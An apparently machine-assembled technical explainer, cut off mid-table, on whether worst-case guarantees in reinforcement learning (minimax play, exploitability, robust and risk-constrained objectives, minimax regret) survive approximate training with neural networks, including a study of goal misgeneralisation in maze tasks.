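# Do worst-case safety guarantees survive when reinforcement learning only approximates them?

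## What does a worst-case guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most research in the field aims at a good average result. A smaller part aims at the worst case, where the agent should lose little to any opponent, keep working under any disturbance up to a stated size, or keep the harm it causes within a set limit. Theorems support these aims, but they generally apply to an exact solution of the mathematical problem, whereas training produces a neural network that solves it approximately.

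### Policies, returns and training

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. A random policy assigns a probability to each action. A lookup table can hold the policy for a tiny problem, but larger problems use a neural network to compute it.

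One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward that a policy collects in it is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The same policy earns different returns in different episodes because the environment involves chance and the policy may too. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore maximises the expected return, the average over all possible episodes weighted by their probability.

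During training, the agent runs episodes with its current policy, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions followed by high returns more likely. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to supply the transition probabilities. But training stops when the computing budget runs out or the scores level off, and neither shows that the policy is the best one available.

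### Games, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the first player's expected return when that player uses policy $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\sigma$. A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent, so the best response to $\pi$ is the $\sigma$ that makes $J(\pi, \sigma)$ as small as possible. The minimax objective is to choose the $\pi$ whose result against its own best response is best:

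$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \sigma)$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders give the same number in any game with a finite table of payoffs. That number, $v$, is the value of the game. A player can therefore announce a minimax policy in advance without losing anything, as long as the random draws stay secret.

The two players' minimax policies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy may not be a minimax policy. Equilibria still exist with three players, but following one does not guarantee a player a minimum return if the other two deviate from it. Equilibria are also harder to find outside the two-player zero-sum case, and *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) notes that even an approximate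 one is then computationally hard to reach in general.

Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a policy, compared with equilibrium play:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who picks each action with probability 1/3 is equally likely to win, lose or tie, whatever the opponent does. The player's expected return is therefore always 0, the value of the game, so the exploitability is also 0.

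Suppose a policy plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the policy loses 0.1 per game on average. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.1 per game. Mixing the three moves earns a weighted average of these results, so it can't beat always playing paper. Paper is therefore a best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.1. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that every deterministic policy in this game is maximally exploitable.

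The player who always chooses paper is a simple version of an adversarial policy, a policy trained only to make one particular victim fail while following the rules of their shared environment. Such a policy need not be good in general, and this player loses every game against scissors.

If an investigator had tried only rock and scissors against the 40/30/30 policy, the strongest attack found would have broken even, and the policy would have looked unexploitable. The adversary gap is how far the strongest adversary found by search or training falls short of the strongest possible, and here it is 0.1. Trying paper as well would close the gap, but in games too large to search completely, its size is usually unknown.

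Even an exploitability of zero guarantees less than it may seem to. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the uniform player still averages 0, while always playing paper would earn 1 per game. The guarantee also covers only the average return. Over 100 games, the uniform player's total score has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the player loses 10 points or more in roughly one such run out of eight. The 40/30/30 policy loses 10 points on average to paper over the same number of games.

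Published exploitability figures aren't always directly comparable, because the definitions differ. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compute each player's shortfall from the game value, as in the formula above, and average over the players. Rudolph and colleagues also average over the two players, but *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two shortfalls. If both players use the 40/30/30 policy, averaging gives 0.1 and adding gives 0.2.

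### The four objectives

An adversary here means whatever picks the opponent's moves, the disturbance or the environment so as to make the policy do badly. The opponent in a game is one example. Every guarantee needs an uncertainty set, which is the full range of opponents, disturbances or environments that it covers. For the minimax objective in a game, the set contains every policy that the rules allow the opponent. The set excludes an opponent who can predict the random number generator, who would beat the uniform rock-paper-scissors player every time.

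The same idea applies when the adversary is nature. A designer may know the friction of a floor only to within a range, or expect gusts of wind up to a certain force. The objective is then the best expected return under the least favourable dynamics $P$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[G]$$

In some versions the adversary picks the dynamics once, and in others it picks a new disturbance at every step. The guarantee normally still bounds an expectation, taken over whatever randomness remains after the adversary has chosen. If the adversary controls every source of randomness and the policy is deterministic, no randomness remains, so the bound holds in every episode. In either case, the guarantee doesn't cover a floor even slightly more slippery than the range allows.

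Worst-case return has an awkward feature when some environments are hopeless. If one of them yields a return of zero whatever the agent does, and returns are never negative, then every policy has the same worst case and the objective cannot separate good policies from bad ones. Regret avoids this by comparing a policy with what was achievable. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for a family $\Theta$ of environments, or levels, such as mazes with different layouts. With $V(\pi; \theta)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret and the objective are

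$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta), \qquad \min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi; \theta)$$

Worst-case return and worst-case regret can rank the same policies differently. Suppose the best possible return is 10 in an easy level and 1 in a hard one. Policy X earns 2 in the easy level and 1 in the hard one, while policy Y earns 10 and 0.9. X has the higher worst-case return (1 against 0.9), but Y has the lower worst-case regret, because it falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible return, while X falls up to 8 short.

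The lowest regret an agent can reach depends on what it observes. If it can tell which level it is in, it could in principle reach zero regret in every level. Otherwise it may have to compromise between levels, in which case even the ideal policy has some regret.

A constrained objective treats harm separately from reward. Each step carries a safety cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected return while the expected total cost $C$ of an episode stays within a budget $d$:

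$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

The uncertainty here is just the environment's own randomness, since there is no opponent and usually only one environment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A limit on mean energy use works poorly in this case because a car that meets it can still run flat on some trips.

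Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, put numbers on the problem. With a budget of 25, a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It satisfies the constraint comfortably, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is meant to catch this. It is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

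$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stay at or below. For the policy in the example, the CVaR at 10% is 100, so a budget of 25 on CVaR rules it out. One can also read CVaR as a worst case, because it equals the highest expected cost that an adversary could produce by making any episode up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it really is.

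CVaR is still an average, though. If nine of the worst ten episodes each have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 150, their mean is 24 and the policy passes.

| Objective | Quantity under the bound | Uncertainty set | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax against an opponent | Return, from below | All opponent policies within the rules | In expectation |
| Worst case over disturbances or dynamics | Return, from below | All disturbances or dynamics within stated limits | In expectation, or in every episode if no chance remains |
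| Minimax regret | Shortfall from the best possible return | All environments in a stated family | In expectation, within each environment |
| Constrained, expected cost | Mean cost per episode | One environment's own randomness | In expectation |
| Constrained, CVaR | Mean cost of the worst fraction of episodes | One environment's own randomness | On average over that fraction |

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations, which range from a limit on expected cost to a requirement that the cost stay within its limit at every step with probability one. They note that the stricter, probability-one versions usually give more safety and less reward.

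A limit on an average can sometimes also limit a probability. The chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that expected number to 0.01 also limits the chance to 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function built on this idea. Without discounting, the probability limit follows exactly. With $\gamma$ below 1, there is a small violation, which shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and which a tighter budget can remove. However, meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the limit on the expected number. A policy that spends 50 steps in danger in 1% of episodes, and none in the rest, meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, far above 0.01.

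### Solutions, algorithms and trained networks

Every guarantee so far applies to a policy that solves its objective exactly. For instance, a minimax policy earns at least the game value in expectation against any opponent. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a policy, and it does not apply to a policy just because it was trained to be minimax.

A convergence theorem is a different claim, because it concerns an algorithm. In fictitious play, for example, each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to their observed frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the exploitability of the players' average policies tends to zero. But in rock-paper-scissors, each player uses a single action per round unless best responses tie, so the latest policy can have an exploitability of 1 while the average approaches uniform play.

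Some convergence theorems also give a rate. For counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that has been central to computer poker, Murphy gives a bound inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

These proofs assume steps that a computer can carry out exactly when it stores the policy as a table. Neural versions replace exact best responses and exact averages with learned approximations. Murphy states that neural fictitious self-play converges if the network's estimates of action values converge to the optimal ones, but this condition assumes much of what needs to be shown. How approximation errors affect the final bound is a separate question.

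Constrained training has the same difficulty. A common method, the Lagrangian, subtracts a penalty for cost from the return and raises the penalty while the measured cost exceeds the budget. Tetteh and Fleming observe that with neural networks this does not guarantee that even the mean cost stays within the budget. Wachi and colleagues, in their comparison, list no guarantee of safety or optimality for several widely used algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation. For others, they list a safety guarantee that holds only after convergence, not during training.

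A certificate is a checked proof or statistical bound about one trained policy, under stated assumptions. It holds regardless of how the policy was produced. Checking the 40/30/30 policy against rock, paper and scissors is enough to prove that no opponent can take more than 0.1 per game from it on average, even though the policy is not a minimax one and no theorem predicted this result. For larger games, Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute the exact exploitability of trained networks, and the resulting figure serves much the same purpose. The figure applies only to that network in that game, so a network retrained from a different random start needs its own check.

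## Which errors can a worst-case bound absorb, and which break it?

A policy that only approximates the minimax solution can still have a useful worst-case bound if every error has a known limit. Suppose a policy $\pi$ scores 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, against $\hat\sigma$, the strongest adversary that training produced. If the adversary gap is at most 0.02, no adversary in the uncertainty set can push the score below 0.86. If the gap has no known limit, 0.88 is only an upper limit on the worst-case score, because an untried adversary may push it much lower.

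### From a measured score to a bound

A poorly trained policy scores badly against a strong adversary, so its error shows in the score. If the minimax value were 0.95, the policy above would fall at least 0.07 short of it, but the bound of 0.86 would still hold. A poorly trained adversary instead raises the score, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

The 0.88 is also an average over a finite number of episodes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error in an average of independent results. For $n$ episodes with returns between 0 and 1, the true mean is at least the measured mean minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$, with probability at least $1-\beta$. At 95% confidence, this correction is 0.012 for 10,000 episodes, which lowers the bound from 0.86 to 0.848. With 1,000 episodes, the bound drops to 0.821. Running more episodes doesn't reduce the adversary gap, because it only measures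 performance against the same adversary more precisely.

The uncertainty set may also omit the real threat, $\sigma_{\text{real}}$. Let $e_{\text{set}}$ be the amount by which the policy does worse against it than against the worst member of the set, or zero if it does no worse. The full bound is then

$$J(\pi, \sigma_{\text{real}}) \ge \hat J_n(\pi, \hat\sigma) - e_{\text{sampling}} - e_{\text{gap}} - e_{\text{set}}$$

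where $\hat J_n$ is the measured score. Sometimes a designer can limit the last term. If the return falls by at most 0.5 per unit of friction, and the real floor lies 0.1 outside the modelled range, then $e_{\text{set}}$ is at most 0.05 and the bound becomes 0.798. But if the designer modelled gusts of wind and the actual problem is a blocked sensor, there is usually no such rate to use. One term without a known limit makes the whole bound useless, however small the other terms are.

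### Average and maximum errors

Theory can limit the gap between a trained policy and equilibrium play if it starts from the errors at individual states. In a zero-sum Markov game, both players' actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, treats each state as a small game of its own, whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate $w$ of what the next state is worth. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

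$$\mathrm{Gap} \le \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\Delta + \lVert \mathcal{T}w - w \rVert_\infty\right)$$

The left side is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, maximized over starting states. On the right, $\Delta$ is the most they could gain by deviating in any one state's small game, and the last term is the largest difference, over all states, between the estimate $w$ for a state and the value of the small game there.

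With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can reach 100, and the bound multiplies the sum of the two local errors by 20,000. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, that sum must be at most 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap may be much smaller than the inequality allows. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) derives a bound with the same squared term for three older algorithms. An error $\varepsilon$ in the value estimates and an error $\varepsilon'$ in choosing the best actions given those estimates cause a loss of at most $(2\gamma\varepsilon + \varepsilon')/(1-\gamma)^2$.

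Training a neural network, however, reduces the average error over the states it visits. Suppose the network is exact in 9,999 of every 10,000 visits and off by 1 in the other, which is always to the same rare state. The average error is 0.0001 and the maximum is 1. Ordinary opponents seldom reach that state, but an adversary has an incentive to, and if it can get there in every episode, the policy fails every time. Testing on more ordinary play hardly helps, because most of the extra states are common ones.

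Theorists convert an average error into a guarantee by multiplying it by a coefficient that measures how much the distribution of states changes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines one version, the distribution mismatch coefficient, as the largest ratio of a state's frequency under the policy of interest to its weight in the training distribution. If an adversary raises the frequency of the bad state from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the coefficient is at least 1,000 and the average error grows from 0.0001 to 0.1. If training gives a reachable state no weight, the coefficient is infinite. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes that earlier bounds of this type all depend on such coefficients, and that a known example shows this dependence is necessary.

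Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, give a very small case in which neglected situations make the problem unsolvable. The first player wants a high payoff, the second wants a low one, and an algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset that never includes the pair $(a_2, b_1)$:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 or 1 (no data) | 0.75 |

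If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$ with value 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$ with value 0.75. The data cover equilibrium play in both cases, but no amount of such data can show which game is being played. The first player's safest choice is to mix the two actions equally, which leaves the worst case 0.125 below the value in either game. Cui and Du prove that the data must cover everything that can happen when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other deviates. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that a single agent needs much less, because data that cover one optimal policy are enough.

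Most methods for training neural networks to play games collect their own data, so they can fill such gaps, but only in situations the players reach during training. Rudolph and colleagues observe that success in large games depends on playing well in a vast number of situations the policy has never visited.

An average can be enough if each term is already a local worst case. For perturbed observations, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that uses such an average. They take the largest change that a permitted perturbation could make to the policy's action probabilities at each state, then average over the states the unperturbed policy visits. The constant in their bound still contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

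### Errors over many steps

A policy with a failure chance of 0.001 per step fails at least once in 1,000 independent steps with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.00001.

Real failures are rarely independent. At the same average of 0.001 failures per step, the share of 1,000-step episodes that go wrong can range from 0.1%, if the failures fill a few episodes completely, to 100%, if every episode contains exactly one. The expected number of failures per episode is an upper bound on this share in either case. That bound is 10% for 100-step episodes but 100% for 1,000-step episodes, where it is useless.

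The source of the 0.001 matters more than whether failures are independent. If it is an upper limit that holds at every step, after any history and against any adversary, 63% is a valid upper limit for the whole episode even when failures are dependent. If it is a frequency measured in ordinary play, it doesn't limit how often the policy fails against an adversary who looks for conditions that make it fail.

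Lost reward also accumulates, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ acting as the number of steps. The factor of 20,000 in Zhang's bound is the product of 100 and 200. The 100 only converts local errors on a scale from 0 to 1 into returns of up to 100. The 200 amplifies the errors, so local errors of 0.005% of the full range can add up to 1% of the largest possible return.

### Why gradient training may not settle

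All these bounds assume a given error size, but training must also make the errors small. The usual method moves each player's parameters a little in the direction that improves that player's own result, and it can fail on very simple problems.

Let $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. At $(0, 0)$ neither can gain by moving alone. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, work through this game as a simplified model of training two neural networks against each other. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

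$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the mixed terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The players therefore spiral outward, moving farther from the equilibrium at every step. Starting at $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium is 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. A smaller step size slows the spiral but can't reverse it. This happens even though both players follow their exact gradients, with no randomness.

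Small changes to the procedure make a large difference. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the new $x$, they stay within a limited distance but keep circling. With extrapolation, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and use them to move from the original point. This multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ per step, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance falls to 0.007 after 1,000 steps.

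Circling also occurs in games with several moves and hidden information. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves that follow the regularised leader, a standard family of learning rules, keeps returning close to earlier policies in such games. Changing the rewards in certain ways makes these rules converge, but to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. The paper shows how to recover the original equilibrium when that equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability. Otherwise, a worst-case bound must also account for the error caused by the difference between the two games.

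### The average policy and the last network

Many convergence proofs get around the cycling by averaging. Online learning theory uses "regret" in a slightly different sense, for the total payoff that a player loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best single strategy in hindsight. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, restate a classic result for two-player zero-sum games:

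$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_1(T) + \mathrm{Reg}_2(T)}{T}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the strategies each player used. If each player's regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average strategies have a gap of 0.02. The equation does not bound the gap for the last round's strategies, and play can cycle or behave chaotically from round to round while the averages converge. Averaging also requires the strategies to stay bounded, as action probabilities always do. In the game $xy$, the average converges when the players take turns, but Gidel and colleagues show that it diverges when they move simultaneously.

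Proofs for the last policy exist, but convergence can be slower. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies players who see only their own payoffs. Their average policies can approach equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, but no method can guarantee better than $T^{-1/4}$ for their last policies. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of equilibrium takes around 10,000 rounds for the average policy and 100 million for the last. The last policy can converge more slowly because an opponent close to its minimax policy may make all of a player's actions earn nearly the same, so the player learns little from each round. If players could see each other's actions, the last policy could converge at the faster rate.

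Zhang achieves the $T^{-1/4}$ rate in Markov games, improving on a rate slower than $T^{-1/9}$. The proof covers policies in table form and assumes that play reaches every state within a limited expected time, whatever policies the players use. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because players can avoid a particular position forever.

Even producing the average policy is difficult with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the average in fictitious play means picking one past policy at random before each game and playing it to the end. Doing this exactly requires storing every past network. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) instead trains another network to imitate the average, which introduces imitation error.

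Averaging the networks' weights uses fewer resources, but it generally gives a different policy. For example, suppose a network with input $z$ has two hidden units that compute $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$, and it outputs the first minus the second, which is $z$. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with their output weights swapped to match, so it computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

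In experiments with deep networks, *Parle* (2017) reports a validation error of close to 90% after simply averaging weights, and 18.7% when corresponding units are matched first. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that averaging can work when the error does not rise along the straight line between two networks' weights, as can happen with networks from the same training run. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024), which merges game-playing policies by averaging their weights, explicitly assumes that averaged weights approximate averaged outputs when the weights are similar. Policies that have cycled during training may not meet that condition.

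A correct average of past policies has to weight each one by how likely it was to have made the moves so far. Averaging their outputs separately at each step leaves out this weighting. Suppose one policy always plays left twice and another always plays right twice. Drawing one of them before the game never produces left followed by right, but averaging their action probabilities at each step produces it a quarter of the time.

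### How hard is the search?

Better algorithms might avoid cycling in practice, but the shape of the objective limits what any efficient algorithm can guarantee. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $(x-y)^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the maximiser moves $y$ to 1, the minimiser follows with $x$, the maximiser moves back to 0, and the minimiser follows again, returning them to where they started. No pair $(x, y)$ satisfies both players. The minimiser can still limit the loss to 1/4 by choosing $x = 1/2$, so a worst-case bound can exist even without an equilibrium pair.

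Von Neumann's theorem rules this out when the objective is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the minimiser's variables and concave (roughly dome-shaped) in the maximiser's. Expected payoffs have this form in a matrix game where the variables are action probabilities, but generally not when the variables are neural network weights.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, analyse objectives that lack this structure but are smooth, meaning that neither the function nor its slope changes abruptly. They prove that deciding whether an equilibrium pair exists is NP-hard, even if a fairly large error is acceptable. They also study local solutions, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. A local solution always exists if $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ is the maximum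 rate at which the objective's slope changes. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

The hardness is unconditional for algorithms that can only query the function and its gradient at chosen points. The number of queries must grow exponentially in at least one of the dimension, the required precision $1/\varepsilon$ and the two limits on how sharply the function can vary. Minimising a function of the same kind to a local solution takes a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$. Each improving step in a minimisation lowers the function's value, so the path can never return to an earlier point. In the $(x-y)^2$ game, the value alternates between 0 and 1, so it can't be used to track progress.

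The 2020 proof relies on constraints that couple the players, so the values allowed for $x$ depend on $y$. This limited its relevance to reinforcement learning, where a policy and its adversary usually have separate parameters. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem is hard even for objectives as simple as $xy$ if the two players face different constraints, but its constraints were still coupled. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) showed that finding a local solution remains PPAD-hard without coupling, even when each player picks numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other.

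These theorems concern the hardest smooth functions. They don't show that any particular robot or game is hard, and researchers have proved convergence under several sets of conditions:

| Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, convex-concave objective | Gradient-based methods approach an equilibrium pair at a polynomial rate | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Nonconvex for the minimiser, concave for the maximiser | Many algorithms converge at polynomial rates | Bernasconi and Castiglioni |
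| Nonconvex-nonconcave objective | Convergence only locally or with additional structure | Bernasconi and Castiglioni |
| Zero-sum matrix game, own payoffs only | Last policy converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ | Fiegel and colleagues |
| Zero-sum Markov game in table form, every state reachable | Last policy converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ | Zhang |

Training may also converge to something weaker than a minimax policy. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) study training against an adversary that perturbs observations. They prove that training approaches a stationary policy, where the gradient of the worst-case return is zero, rather than the best policy overall. Their bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks as training continues and another that does not, because it is proportional to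 the adversary's approximation error. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly and that the estimated return is strongly convex in the adversary's parameters near the solution. Even if the gradient were exactly zero, so that small changes to the policy no longer helped, its worst-case return could still be poor.

Testing a finished policy is easier than training one because the policy no longer changes. Only the adversary is being optimised, so the two-player cycling disappears. If the policy's return varies smoothly with the adversary's parameters, gradient descent can efficiently find an approximate local minimum. But another adversary, far away in parameter space, may push the return much lower, and a local search cannot measure this adversary gap.

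## Does training on the hardest environments deliver the regret bound?

In unsupervised environment design, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. With neural networks, training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what an approximate solution would still guarantee and tested whether current methods achieve it.

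### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

Their main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. If the cheese is then moved, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still finds its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

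Training can correct the mistake only on some maze levels. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true goal, so training there never penalises pursuing the wrong goal. In a revealing level, a policy can be best for the wrong goal and still fall more than $C$ short of the best true return. The dangerous case is when revealing levels make up a small share $p$ of the levels in training but a large share $q$ of those in deployment.

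### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises expected return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $p \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return in training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than $qC$.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy does what is best for the wrong goal in every level, and in revealing levels it chooses a way of doing so that loses more than $C$. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $p$, within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $q$ of levels. With $p = 0.01$, $C = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, the policy is within 0.01 of perfect in training but more than 0.5 short of perfect in deployment.

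The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return in deployment, whatever the values of $p$ and $q$. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that solution has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.
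3. An average of numbers that are all at most $\varepsilon$ is also at most $\varepsilon$, however deployment weights the levels.

The guarantee covers incompetence as well as misgeneralisation, because the proof does not depend on the wrong goal. A policy that is nearly optimal in every level is nearly optimal on any mixture of levels. The converse also holds, because a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every mixture must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution.

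The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits an average in the first theorem and a maximum in the second. The same amount of training could therefore leave a small $\varepsilon$ for the first objective and a large one for the second. The theorems compare policies at equal tolerances, but they don't show that training can reach the same tolerance equally easily for both objectives.

An imperfect adversary weakens the bound only gradually. If it always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the guarantee becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. As in the general error bound, this adversary gap $\eta$ must have a known upper limit.

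The second theorem also relies on conditions that a designer would have to check. The sets of levels, states and actions must be finite, and the policy must observe everything relevant about its level. Training must be able to produce revealing levels, and the reward function must be correct in those levels. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because designers tend to test a reward function on common cases. If the function wrongly gives reward for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, the adversary will measure regret against that incorrect reward and training will reinforce the mistake.

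### How the adversary finds levels

Domain randomisation, the standard alternative, draws new training levels from a fixed distribution instead of having an adversary choose them, so revealing levels appear at their natural rate $p$.

PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to generate levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, to solve them. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note that learned generators have trouble keeping their levels varied, and that methods that replay stored levels tend to do better.

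Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer. In the robust version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the agent trains only on levels from the buffer, which held 4,096. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, each edit made twelve changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. These edits could produce variants of a revealing level but could not make an ordinary level revealing.

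Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the experiments compared two estimates. The first was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. The second used the highest possible return instead, computed exactly. For a maze with one piece of cheese, this only takes a shortest-path calculation. Most designers could not compute that maximum for a realistic task, so the results with the second estimate show what the methods could do if regret were estimated better.

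### Three grid worlds

The experiments used 13-by-13 mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, revealing levels have the cheese at a random position. In Cheese on a Dish, the dish is under the cheese in ordinary levels but the two are apart in revealing levels, and touching the dish ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses up one key per chest and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Collecting every key is sensible in ordinary levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in revealing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

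The share of revealing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With the settings used, PLR draws roughly 3 million random levels during a run of 200 million training steps, so at 0.001% only about 30 of them are revealing. The test measured average return on 256 revealing levels.

| Method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
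| Domain randomisation | Fails below about 10% | Works from about 1% | Fails below about 10% |
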